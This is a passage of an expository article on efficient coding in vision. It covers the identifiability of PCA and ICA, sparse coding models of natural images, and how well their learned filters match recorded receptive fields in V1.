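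$$L + \lambda\left(\lVert W_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2\right)$$

Rotating the units doesn't change this sum, but stretching them does. For example, a unit with one encoder weight and one decoder weight can reproduce its input with weights of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or with weights of 2 and ½, for a penalty of 4.25λ. Kunin and colleagues proved that weight decay makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder and narrows the choice of C from all invertible matrices to the orthogonal ones (rotations and reflections). A penalty on the product W₂W₁ doesn't narrow the choice at all, because C does not change the product.

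Weight decay also explains Plaut's observation. It multiplies each principal direction in the reconstruction by 1 − λ/σ², where σ² is the variance along that direction. With λ = 0.4, the reconstruction in the example keeps 90 per cent of x₁ and 80 per cent of x₂. Because these fractions differ, the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, can recover the two directions from the decoder as a whole. The individual units can still be any rotation of them.

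Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, removed the rotational ambiguity by giving each unit a different penalty. The loss is then lowest when the units with the smallest penalties represent the directions of highest variance. In the example, with penalties of 0.2 and 0.4, the lowest possible loss is 1.21 if the first unit represents x₁ and the second x₂, and 1.24 if they are swapped. Bao and colleagues proved that the best solution is unique except for the sign of each unit.

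They also studied nested dropout, an earlier method that repeatedly picks a random position in the list of units and switches off all the units after it. The first unit often has to work alone, so it learns the best single component, and the first two units have to form the best pair. The various forms of training compare as follows, assuming that the variances are distinct and the penalties are small enough to keep every component:

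| Training | Freedom left at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error alone | Any invertible mixing of the units |
| Penalty on the product W₂W₁ | Any invertible mixing of the units |
| Equal weight decay on encoder and decoder | Rotations and reflections |
| Unequal weight decay | Sign of each unit |
| Nested dropout | Sign and scale of each unit |
| Sanger's rule | Sign of each unit |

In practice, training may not reach these optima. Bao and colleagues found that gradient descent on an autoencoder with unequal penalties quickly finds the right subspace and then rotates very slowly towards the right axes. The example suggests why. Choosing the wrong plane raises the reconstruction error from 0.1 to at least 2, but swapping the units within the right plane raises the loss by only 0.03. The problem gets worse as the number of units grows. On synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions and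 a large code, neither unequal weight decay nor a non-random version of nested dropout came close to the right axes within 50,000 passes through the data. The failure is hard to detect from the loss, which is already near its minimum.

Learning doesn't have to be slow. Bao and colleagues also designed an update, closely related to Sanger's, that rotates the units directly, and it found the axes much faster. But even when an objective provably has a unique optimum, a network that stopped training early may have learned different features, and features can still be changing after the loss curve flattens.

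### Principal components of photographs

Even if training finds the principal components, they do not explain the receptive fields of simple cells. Olshausen and Field showed this in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* before presenting their own method. They used Sanger's rule to compute all 64 components of 8 × 8 patches from natural scenes. The components were not localised, and the vast majority looked nothing like any known receptive field in the cortex. The first few were oriented, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that PCA had discovered edges.

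To check this, Olshausen and Field considered images with the same amplitude spectrum as natural scenes but random phases. Each grating keeps its natural strength but is shifted at random, which destroys the edges and leaves a cloudy texture. The principal components of these images looked identical to those of natural scenes. The first few components are oriented because they combine a small number of coarse gratings, which contain most of the variance.

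PCA gives this result because it uses only the covariance between pairs of pixels, which depends on the power spectrum and not on the phases. If the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them, the principal components are gratings that extend across the whole image. This is exact for an image that wraps around at its edges and approximate for a small patch. A simple cell, by contrast, responds to a small part of the visual field, and nothing in the covariance distinguishes one part from another.

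Sanger had earlier drawn a more hopeful conclusion from a similar experiment. He trained 16 units on smoothed random noise and found that one resembled the receptive field of a retinal ganglion cell and others resembled those of cortical simple cells. He suggested that the visual system might be computing something like principal components, though he did not claim that it learns by his rule. But his noise contained no edges, so oriented filters like these are not evidence that a system has learned about edges. He had also faded each noise image towards its borders with a Gaussian window, which confined the filters to the middle. Many of the other units matched no receptive field known in primate visual cortex.

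### The rotation that whitening leaves

PCA at least has unequal variances with which to choose its axes, and whitening removes them. If a matrix V whitens the data to a variance of 1, the covariance of the outputs z = Vx is the identity matrix I. Applying any rotation R to the outputs gives a covariance of

$$R\, I\, R^\top = R R^\top = I$$

Whitened outputs stay white when rotated. For example, photographs can be whitened by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation, which gives filters that spread across the image. The compact centre–surround filters of retinal theory whiten equally well, and the two sets of filters are rotations of each other.

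With Gaussian data, no further measurement can determine the rotation. The probability density of whitened Gaussian data is proportional to exp(−|z|²/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the data changes neither the density nor any average computed from it. An objective could still select one set of axes by adding a constraint that treats directions differently, such as a limit on wiring, but the choice would then come from the constraint and not from the images. This may partly explain why the retinal model of Jun and colleagues did not produce centre–surround filters from Gaussian images.

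Non-Gaussian data can settle the rotation. Take two independent sources that are each zero 90 per cent of the time and otherwise equal to √10 or −√10 with equal probability. They have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so they are already white. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the outputs (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which are also white but differ in other ways:

| | Original sources | Rotated outputs |
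|---|---|---|
| Variance of each | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Time each is zero | 90% | 81.5% |
| Average fourth power of each | 10 | 6.5 |
| Time both are non-zero | 1% | 18% |
| Expected if the two were independent | 1% | 3.4% |

The rotated outputs are uncorrelated but far from independent, since they tend to be active together. Their distributions are also closer to a Gaussian, which has an average fourth power of 3 when its variance is 1.

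Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such differences to find linear filters whose outputs are as independent as possible. One way to do this is to rotate the outputs to lower the sum of their separate entropies. Rotation does not change their joint entropy, so a lower sum means the outputs are less dependent. A Gaussian variable has the highest entropy for a given variance, so the search favours outputs that are far from Gaussian. Olshausen and Field describe this strategy as a search for what Barlow called a minimum-entropy code.

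ICA assumes that the data are x = As, where the sources s are independent and A is an unknown invertible matrix. If at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them uniquely apart from order, sign and scale. Two Gaussian sources scaled to equal variance stay independent under any rotation, so the data can't distinguish the original sources from rotated ones. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that contributes to both is Gaussian. Mixing a non-Gaussian source into two outputs therefore makes those outputs dependent, which is why a single Gaussian source is allowed.

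The condition applies to data that fit the model. Photographs may not fit it, because objects in them hide one another instead of adding together. ICA can still search for the most independent linear outputs, which for photographs are localised, oriented filters. The guarantee also assumes as many sources as inputs, so an overcomplete dictionary, with more elements than the input has dimensions, needs separate conditions.

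### Nonlinear encoders

If the encoder can be any smooth function, independence no longer determines the features, even for non-Gaussian data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that independent outputs then always exist and are far from unique. A simple construction for two inputs passes x₁ through its own cumulative distribution, the curve that Laughlin compared with the fly's response, to give an output spread evenly between 0 and 1. It then passes x₂ through its cumulative distribution *given* x₁. This second output is also evenly spread, whatever the value of x₁, so the two outputs are independent. But the first output depends only on x₁, even if x₁ was a mixture of several sources, and starting with x₂ would have given a different answer.

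The true sources are not the only possible set of independent outputs. One could reshape each source until it was Gaussian, then rotate the results to get new outputs that are just as independent but mix the sources together. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) uses a similar argument about deep networks that aim to give each underlying factor in the data, such as an object's colour or position, its own unit. It proves that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the model and the data. Those assumptions could restrict which functions the encoder may compute or add information, such as the order in which the inputs arrived.

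## How does a sparse code produce filters like those of V1?

Sparse coding keeps the decoder linear but lets the code depend nonlinearly on the image. When trained on photographs, it learns the small oriented patterns that PCA misses.

### The model and its algorithm

Olshausen and Field describe an image patch x, which is a list of pixel values, as a sum of dictionary elements φᵢ (they call them basis functions). Each element has a coefficient aᵢ, which says how much of it the patch contains. The elements stay the same from patch to patch and the coefficients change. For each patch the model minimises

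$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i \varphi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparseness penalty, weighted by λ. Olshausen and Field tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²) for S and got similar results. Each of these functions penalizes activity spread over several coefficients more than the same activity in one. With |a|, the penalty is 1 for the coefficient vector (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.707, 0.707), which has the same length. A squared penalty would be 1 for both, because rotating the coefficients doesn't change it.

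Training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the algorithm holds the elements fixed and adjusts the coefficients for one patch until they settle. Each coefficient changes at the rate

$$\dot a_i = \varphi_i \cdot x \;-\; \sum_j (\varphi_i \cdot \varphi_j)\, a_j \;-\; \lambda S'(a_i)$$

The first term measures how well the element matches the patch, the second subtracts whatever the active elements already account for, and the third pushes the coefficient towards zero. In the outer loop, after a batch of patches, the elements take a small step down the gradient of the average E:

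$$\Delta \varphi_i = \eta\, \big\langle a_i\,(x - \hat x) \big\rangle$$

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and η is a learning rate, so each active element moves towards what the reconstruction missed. The algorithm also has to control the elements' lengths. Doubling an element and halving its coefficient gives the same reconstruction at a lower sparseness cost, so the elements would otherwise grow without limit. Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths to keep the variances of all the coefficients equal.

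The outer rule has the same form as Oja's rule for a layer of units, which finds only the principal subspace. But the activities of Oja's units come from applying linear filters to the input, whereas the coefficients here come from a nonlinear settling process. Researchers still use this two-loop scheme, often with a faster inner loop. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) gives the example of iterative shrinkage-thresholding, which alternates a step that reduces the error with a step that shrinks every coefficient.

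### Competition between elements

A code for two-pixel images might have three elements: (1, 0), (0, 1) and their normalised sum, (0.71, 0.71). The first two can rebuild the input (1, 1) with coefficients of 1 and 1, and the third can do it alone with a coefficient of 1.41. If the sparseness penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, it is 2 for the first solution and 1.41 for the second, so minimising it selects the third element and sets the other two coefficients to zero.

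Suppose λ is 0.2 in the settling equation. The first element matches the input with a strength of 1. The third element settles at a coefficient of 1.21 and overlaps the first by 0.71, so it subtracts 0.86 from that match. The remaining 0.14 is too small to overcome the sparseness penalty of 0.2, so the first coefficient stays at zero. Elements at right angles don't overlap, so they don't compete in this way.

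With a very small λ the reconstruction is almost exact, and the coefficients for some other inputs are:

| Input | Coefficient of (1, 0) | Coefficient of (0, 1) | Coefficient of (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first element is zero at the second pixel, yet light there reduces the element's coefficient from 1 to 0. No linear filter behaves like this, because a filter that responded equally to (1, 0) and (1, −1) would have to ignore the second pixel, and would therefore respond the same way to (1, 1).

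Competition is another reason a unit's receptive field can differ from its dictionary element. An experimenter who tested the third unit with a spot on one pixel at a time would never get a response, because each spot exactly matches one of the other elements. The effect is milder in a model trained on photographs. When Olshausen and Field mapped their units with spots at every position, the receptive fields were very similar in form to the dictionary elements but somewhat smaller. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) attributes the smaller size to the sparseness penalty, which makes each unit respond more selectively.

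### Training on photographs

Olshausen and Field trained their model on ten 512-by-512-pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Before training, they filtered the photographs, multiplying the strength of each grating by f·exp(−(f/200)⁴), where f is the grating's frequency in cycles per picture. The rising part of this curve whitens the image. Without it, coarse gratings would dominate the squared error, and reproducing fine detail would barely reduce it. The falling part removes the finest gratings, which contain artefacts of the rectangular pixel grid. Together, the two parts make a band-pass filter much like the one that efficient coding predicts for the retina in bright light.

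The model's dictionary had 192 elements, which started as random patterns. Olshausen and Field trained it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels and updated the elements after every 100 patches. The dictionary became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. At that point the mean squared error was 10 per cent of the image variance.

Nearly all of the learned elements occupied a small part of the patch, had a clear orientation and covered a limited range of spatial frequencies. The main exceptions were the coarsest ones, which spread more widely. Together the elements covered the full range of positions, orientations and scales. On average they were more narrowly tuned to spatial frequency than simple cells, with a bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency) against about 1.5. They were also stubbier than the cells' receptive fields, averaging 1.3 times as long as they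 were wide, against about 2. Olshausen and Field considered these values reasonably similar to those of simple cells. Both measures varied a lot from element to element.

They concluded that two objectives, preserving information and making the code sparse, are enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. They left open whether similar principles could explain why some simple cells prefer one direction of motion, or why complex cells respond as they do.

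### Why edges favour these elements

A sparse code needs elements that are rarely active but each account for much of an image when they are. Oriented, local elements do this well because images contain edges and lines. For example, a vertical line of brightness 1, one pixel wide, in a 16 × 16 patch takes 16 coefficients of 1 to build from single pixels, which sum to 16. Building it from gratings takes between 9 and 15 coefficients, depending on where the line falls, because a thin line is a sum of gratings of every frequency with their phases aligned at one place. A single line-shaped element with unit norm can represent it with one coefficient of 4.

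Edges in photographs curve and break off, so an element that ran right across the patch would seldom fit, and it would take many very short elements to represent an edge. Curvature also limits the range of frequencies an element should cover. Olshausen and Field point out that the gratings that make up a perfectly straight edge are in phase at all frequencies, whereas those in a curved, fractal-like edge are in phase only over a limited range at any one place. Field had found that filters with a bandwidth of about one to two octaves capture this limited alignment best.

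The same paper shows that pairwise pixel statistics are not enough to find such structure. Olshausen and Field measured the joint distribution of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart in a picture of squiggly lines, then synthesised a new image with similar pairwise distributions, but the new image had no lines. When they instead matched the joint distribution of all nine pixels in 3 × 3 blocks, the oriented structure came back, even though the blocks were much smaller than the 8-pixel range of the pairs.

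Sparse coding favours directions along which the data are usually near zero and occasionally far from it. These directions are hard to picture for image patches, where each pixel adds a dimension, but colour has only three dimensions. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, trained a sparse coding model on the colours of individual pixels from 503 natural images, allowing only positive coefficients. After whitening, the distribution of colours had long tails in a few directions. In a model with four elements, two pointed towards red and yellow-green, the directions of two prominent tails. The other two pointed roughly towards black and white, even though brightness has slightly shorter tails than a Gaussian. The model presumably learned these two because of the reconstruction term, since it could not reproduce light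 and dark without them.

### The sparseness cost as a prior

The objective also has a probabilistic reading, which Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, credits to Harpur and Prager, who had independently developed a nearly identical algorithm. Suppose that nature makes an image by drawing each coefficient independently from a distribution proportional to exp(−βS(a)), adding up the elements in those proportions, and then adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each pixel. The negative log probability of a particular image and set of coefficients is

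$$-\log P(x, a) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i \varphi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i S(a_i) + \text{constant}$$

Multiplying by σ² gives E, apart from the constant, with λ = σ²β. The sparseness penalty is therefore the negative log of a prior, the model's distribution for each coefficient before the image is given. Settling finds the most probable coefficients for that image.

All the choices of S that Olshausen and Field tried correspond to priors with a peak at zero and heavy tails. The cost |a| gives a two-sided exponential prior, while a squared cost gives a Gaussian one. If both have variance 1, a coefficient lies within 0.1 of zero 13 per cent of the time under the exponential prior, compared with 8 per cent under the Gaussian, and its magnitude exceeds 4 about 55 times as often.

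On this reading, the best dictionary is the one that makes the training images most probable. Calculating that probability exactly would mean accounting for every set of coefficients that could have produced each image, which is too much to compute. The algorithm uses only the most probable set, and Olshausen argues that this is reasonable when the noise is small. Because of this approximation, the algorithm needs a separate rule to set the lengths of the dictionary elements.

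The prior assumes that the coefficients are independent, which is probably false for photographs. Olshausen expected that no linear code would make the coefficients of natural images fully independent, and suggested a prior that includes dependencies between them. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* takes up this idea by dropping the independence assumption from the sparse coding model. It learns the model's parameters with an objective borrowed from diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from images.

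### Reaching edges through independence

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained oriented filters from an objective with no sparseness term. Their network has a square matrix of filters W, so it has as many outputs u = Wx as pixels. It passes each output through an S-shaped curve g and adjusts W to maximise the joint entropy of the results. This entropy is the sum of the separate entropies minus the information that the outputs share. If g is the cumulative distribution of the outputs, as in Laughlin's fly, each separate entropy is at its maximum. Joint entropy is then highest when the outputs share no information, which is the aim of ICA.

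Olshausen showed that this is the sparse coding problem in a special case. If there is no noise and there are exactly as many independent elements as dimensions, only one set of coefficients reproduces a given image, namely a = Wx, where W is the inverse of the dictionary matrix. The log probability of the image becomes

$$\log P(x) = \log\lvert\det W\rvert - \beta \sum_i S(w_i \cdot x) + \text{constant}$$

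where wᵢ is the i-th row of W. The determinant prevents W from shrinking to nothing, which would otherwise be the easiest way to reduce the sparseness cost. Following the gradient of this expression gives Bell and Sejnowski's learning rule, provided that g is the cumulative distribution of the prior.

Choosing g therefore means choosing a prior. Bell and Sejnowski used the logistic curve, whose slope is a peaked distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their objective did assume sparse outputs, as they acknowledge. They add that an ICA algorithm without this assumption would find mostly heavy-tailed components in natural images and a few light-tailed ones.

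If the data are white and W only rotates them, the determinant does not change, so we only need to find the rotation with the lowest sparseness cost. In the earlier example of two white sources that are usually zero, the average summed magnitude is 0.63. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees raises it to 0.85, so minimizing the cost recovers the original axes.

Bell and Sejnowski trained their filters on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They first whitened the patches with compact centre–surround filters, which they compare to those of the retina. After 30 passes through the data, most of the 144 learned filters were local and oriented. Exceptions included a filter for overall brightness and some small checkerboards. The learned filters' outputs were closer to independent than those of PCA or whitening alone, though they were not guaranteed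 to be fully independent.

Because W is square and invertible, Bell and Sejnowski could draw both the filters and the dictionary elements. On the original images, the filters are small and local, while the dictionary elements look like edges that extend across the patch. On whitened images the two look the same, because W is then close to a rotation. A comparison with V1 therefore also depends on whether the filters include the whitening step.

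Finding oriented filters does not show how much more redundancy a sparse code removes than decorrelation alone. Earlier studies disagreed widely on this, according to *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009). Some concluded that correlations beyond pairwise ones are generally insignificant in natural images, while others reported that ICA gained more than 100 per cent over methods that only decorrelate.

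### More elements than dimensions

With a complete dictionary and no noise, the coefficients are linear functions of the image, and each image has only one description. Adding elements makes several descriptions possible. Olshausen and Field (1997) examine this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. When elements overlap, the sparseness penalty leaves only those needed for the image active, so each unit's response is no longer linear, as in the two-pixel example. They suggest that this could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists find in simple cells. The model also predicts how units should influence one another when an animal looks at natural scenes.

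The 1996 dictionary was probably somewhat overcomplete, even though it had only 192 elements and each patch had 256 pixels. The filter applied to the photographs strongly weakens gratings above 200 cycles per picture, and gratings below that limit make up about 48 per cent of the total. That leaves roughly 123 of the 256 dimensions, so the dictionary would have had about one and a half times as many elements as it needed to span them. This is a rough estimate because the cut-off is gradual.

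Standard ICA cannot use the extra elements. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) point out that PCA and ICA both exclude overcomplete codes and do not model noise separately from the signal. If Bell and Sejnowski's network has more outputs than the input has dimensions, the extra outputs drop out. Lewicki and Sejnowski argue in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* that a larger dictionary can fit the distribution of the data more closely, which is one reason to want an overcomplete code.

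The size of the dictionary also affects the shapes of its elements. Small dictionaries yield only Gabor-like elements, but Olshausen (2013) found in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* that other kinds appeared as the number of elements approached ten times the number of dimensions. The larger dictionaries described images with a smaller sum of coefficients at the same accuracy, so the new shapes were an improvement by the model's own standard.

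The colours learned by the model of Belsten and colleagues also depend on the number of elements. With five elements the model gained a blue one, and with six it had red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. These are the colours that people traditionally regard as pure. The model also explains why red and green do not mix. Nearly opposite elements cancel in the reconstruction while their sparsity penalties add up, so using both is wasteful. The match is striking, but the objective does not explain why there should be six elements rather than five or eight.

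### What the result depends on

Preprocessing strongly affects the learned filters. Most of Bell and Sejnowski's filters were thin and tuned to high spatial frequencies, whereas V1 cells cover several octaves. When they ran the same algorithm on Olshausen's filtered photographs, the dictionary elements were Gabor-like patches at several scales, much like those Olshausen and Field found in 1996. Part of the difference between the two studies therefore came from preprocessing. Bell and Sejnowski doubt that the usual low-pass filter is justified, because high spatial frequencies also help to locate sharp edges and can't be identified as noise from the image alone.

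Cutting the images into small patches also affects the results. High-frequency filters are small, so it takes many of them to cover a patch, which partly explains why they make up a large share of the filters Bell and Sejnowski found. Both studies also took patches from random positions, but an animal chooses where to look, and neighbouring neurons in V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Bell and Sejnowski thought that adding these features to the model could change the results.

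Oriented filters can emerge without linear synthesis, the assumption in both models that images are sums of elements. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, showed that for a single unit, sparse coding reduces to Oja's rule with a threshold-like curve applied to the output. The reconstruction then only limits the size of the weights, and a Hebbian rule, Δw ∝ x f(w·x) with f nonlinear, shapes the receptive field. This rule moves the weights towards the filter that maximises the average of F(w·x), where F is the integral of f.

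Brito and Gerstner tried ten choices of f on whitened photographs. Seven of them, including the ones that correspond to sparse coding and ICA, produced local, oriented filters. Reversing the sign of any of these seven produced random-looking patterns. A linear f did not select any particular filter, because every direction in white data has the same variance. The two symmetric functions they tried produced local filters with no orientation. Networks of many units also needed inhibitory connections to keep the units from all learning the same filter. Brito and Gerstner conclude that local receptive fields require neither an overcomplete dictionary nor sparse activity. The variety of filter shapes depended more on the number of units, and on how thoroughly the images had been whitened, than on the choice of f.

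Oriented filters in V1 are therefore good evidence that the cortex is sensitive to structure in natural images beyond pairwise correlations. They are much weaker evidence that it optimizes for sparse activity, since a wide range of learning rules that don't optimize for sparsity produce the same filters.

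## How closely do sparse coding models match recorded V1 cells?

The case for sparse coding in V1 rests on three claims that need separate evidence: the model's filters have the same range of shapes as real receptive fields, V1 activity is sparse, and it is sparse because evolution or learning optimised it for sparseness. A model could match the receptive field shapes even if V1 neurons fired almost constantly, and V1 activity could be sparse for another reason, such as high firing thresholds.

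### Comparing filters one property at a time

Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, compared ICA filters with published measurements of macaque simple cells. They used 4,212 photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns, and ran ICA many times on different subsets. A typical run used 120,000 patches of 18 × 18 pixels.

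Four properties matched reasonably well: the range of spatial frequencies a filter passes, the range of orientations it passes (its orientation bandwidth), its length, and the ratio of its length to its width. The histograms for the filters and the cells did not differ significantly for any of these properties. The most common orientation bandwidth was 20–30 degrees for the filters and 30–40 degrees for the cells, but this difference was within the error bars.

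The test was fairly lenient. The error bars included the large variation between sets of photographs. Waterside scenes, for example, gave quite different filters from woodland scenes. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf also rescaled the filter lengths to fit the cells, because they could not convert pixels into the monkey's visual angle, so the model predicted only the shape of the length histogram.

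The ICA filters clearly failed to match simple cells on a fifth property, preferred spatial frequency. Simple cells prefer a wide range of frequencies, but the filters clustered near the finest scale the pixel grid allowed. The use of still photographs may partly explain this mismatch. In a preliminary analysis of video, van Hateren and van der Schaaf found many filters tuned to low spatial frequencies, which were associated with faster movement.

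### The broad receptive fields that early models missed

In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, Ringach (2002) made a more demanding comparison, between the two-dimensional shapes of model receptive fields and those he recorded in anaesthetised macaques. The model fields were ICA filters from van Hateren's group and sparse coding receptive fields from Olshausen. To map a cell's receptive field, he showed the animal a random sequence of gratings, measured how strongly each one affected the cell's firing, and added up the gratings weighted by those effects. Small eye movements can ruin such a map, so he kept only 70 of his 107 measurements.

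Ringach fitted a Gabor function to each receptive field and measured the size of its Gaussian window in cycles of the grating. This size determines how many bright and dark lobes are visible. If the window's standard deviation across the bars is a quarter of a cycle, the dark weights half a cycle from a bright centre are only 14 per cent as strong as the centre, so the field looks like a single blob. If the standard deviation is half a cycle, those weights are 61 per cent as strong as the centre, and the field has clear dark flanks.

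The macaque cells' receptive fields ranged from round blobs, which respond to almost any orientation, to long fields with several lobes. The ICA filters nearly all had the same shape, apart from their position, orientation and scale. The sparse coding fields varied more, but most also had more lobes than the macaque fields, and neither model produced many blobs. Earlier experimenters had probably overlooked cells with blob-like fields because a search with oriented bars or gratings tends to find cells that prefer an orientation.

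The sparse coding model did better on symmetry. Sharply tuned cells and the model's units both tended to have a bright lobe beside a dark one rather than a central lobe with matching flanks. Ringach thought it was too early to reject the principles behind either model, because the predicted shapes also depend on the photographs, the preprocessing and the algorithm.

### Penalising the number of active units

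Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, investigated the sparseness penalty as a possible cause of the mismatch. The early models use a smooth penalty, which limits the units' average activity but allows many to be slightly active. Rehn and Sommer instead applied a fixed penalty κ for every unit with a non-zero coefficient, regardless of its size.

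The difference is easiest to see when the dictionary elements are at right angles. If an element matches the image with strength c, the λ|a| penalty gives it a coefficient of c − λ when c is greater than λ, and zero otherwise. Under the fixed penalty κ, the coefficient is c when c²/2, the reduction in the error term from using the element, exceeds κ, and zero otherwise. With λ and κ both equal to 0.5, matches of 2 and 0.6 give coefficients of 1.5 and 0.1 under the λ|a| penalty, but 2 and 0 under the fixed penalty.

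When elements overlap, the algorithm must choose the best *set* of units, and no known method does this quickly in every case. Rehn and Sommer designed a network that has three times as many units as input dimensions and finds an approximate solution. They report that it accurately predicts the distribution of receptive field shapes in cat and monkey V1. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, describe the network's receptive fields as a mixture of small unoriented spots, Gabor-like patches and elongated edge detectors.

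However, a fixed penalty for each active unit may not be essential. Zylberberg and colleagues note that a model with the older penalty on summed activity had produced the same variety of receptive field shapes once it had four times as many units as pixels, although nobody had compared those shapes quantitatively with real cells. In *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023), Rentzeperis and colleagues obtained V1-like receptive fields with both kinds of penalty. Penalties closer to a count of active units reconstructed the images better at the same sparseness. This supports them on grounds of efficiency, but it is not evidence from the cortex.

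The right number of units for a model is unclear. Rehn and Sommer cite an estimate that about 100,000 V1 neurons analyse the signals from 196 input fibres, a ratio of about 500 to 1. Their own simulations could not approach that ratio.

### Learning from local information

Real synapses also probably could not follow the models' learning rule. In Olshausen and Field's algorithm, each dictionary element changes in proportion to aᵢ(x − x̂). The reconstruction x̂ depends on every active unit, so updating a single connection would require information about neurons across the network.

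Zylberberg and colleagues built a network called SAILnet that avoids this. Its units accumulate input and fire a spike when they reach a threshold. If unit i fires nᵢ spikes in response to an image x, three rules update its input weights wᵢ, the inhibition Wᵢⱼ it receives from unit j, and its threshold Tᵢ:

$$\Delta w_i \propto n_i(x - n_i w_i), \qquad \Delta W_{ij} \propto n_i n_j - p^2, \qquad \Delta T_i \propto n_i - p$$

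The first learning rule is Oja's rule for a single unit. The second strengthens inhibition between units that fire together more often than independent units would, and the third keeps each unit's average activity close to a small target, p. All three rules use only quantities available at the connection or in the cell itself. Zylberberg and colleagues showed that when activity is very sparse and uncorrelated, the contributions of the other units nearly average out over many images, so Oja's rule approximates the non-local rule that includes them.

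One sparse coding network, trained on Olshausen and Field's whitened photographs, had 1,536 units, six times the number of pixels in each patch. It described each patch with about 75 spikes on average. Its receptive fields included unoriented spots, Gabor-like patches and long edge detectors, and they covered the full range of shapes in a set of macaque cells supplied by Ringach. This does not show that each shape is equally common in the model and the monkey. The comparison also used only 116 of the 250 macaque receptive fields, because the others could not be fitted properly with a Gabor function.

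SAILnet complicates the claim that V1 optimises sparseness. It minimises reconstruction error while holding firing rates at a target, so sparseness is a constraint rather than an objective. Sparse activity also helps the network learn from local information, and V1 might be sparse for that reason even if firing fewer spikes had no benefit in itself.

SAILnet also predicts that units with overlapping receptive fields inhibit one another most, and that the strengths of inhibitory connections roughly follow a lognormal distribution, with many weak connections and a few strong ones. These predictions would distinguish it from models that only reproduce receptive fields, but they are hard to test because inhibition between two excitatory neurons in the cortex passes through at least one other cell.

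### A test that includes complex cells

In the conference abstract *Are receptive fields in visual cortex quantitatively consistent with efficient coding?* (2017), Almasi, Cloherty and colleagues extended the comparison beyond simple cells. They recorded 94 neurons in three anaesthetised cats shown white noise, and classified 26 as simple, 38 as complex and 30 as mixed. They described each neuron with a model that can combine several filters and square their outputs. They then trained units of the same form on natural images, assuming that responses are sparse and independent.

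| Property | Recorded cells | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Most common orientation bandwidth | 60–90° | 30–60° |
| Most common spatial frequency bandwidth | about 2 octaves | about 1 octave |
| Cells whose filters have matching orientations (within 15°) | about 60% | about 40% |
| Cells with two squared filters about a quarter of a cycle apart | 80% | 50% |

The last row applies only to cells with two squared filters. When the two filters are a quarter of a cycle apart, the sum of their squared outputs depends little on an edge's exact position, which is the defining property of a complex cell. This arrangement was less common in the model than it is in the cortex.

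The discrepancies persisted when Almasi and colleagues changed the source of the images and the amount of compression. They concluded that the real receptive fields appear suboptimal for efficient coding, but added that their model had no noise and one with noise might match better. The stimulus used to map the cells could also matter, because retinal cells have different receptive fields under white noise and natural movies. The same may be true of V1, in which case cells mapped with white noise are not quite the right comparison for a model trained on photographs.

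The models are too sharply tuned compared with the cells, as they were with Ringach's data. Even van Hateren and van der Schaaf's filters had slightly narrower orientation tuning than the cells. This seems unlikely to be an accident of one set of recordings.

### Is V1 activity sparse?

Sparseness can describe one neuron's responses to many images (lifetime sparseness) or many neurons' responses to one image (population sparseness). A common measure for n responses r₁ to rₙ is

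$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \left(\sum_i r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}$$

It is 0 if all the responses are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero.

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse coding and decorrelation in primary visual cortex during natural vision*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques while showing them movies that imitated the stimulation a V1 cell receives as the eyes move across a natural scene. The smallest movies covered only the classical receptive field, the area where a stimulus alone can make the cell fire, and the larger ones also covered the area around it. The larger movies made individual cells more selective, increased sparseness and reduced the correlations between pairs of cells.

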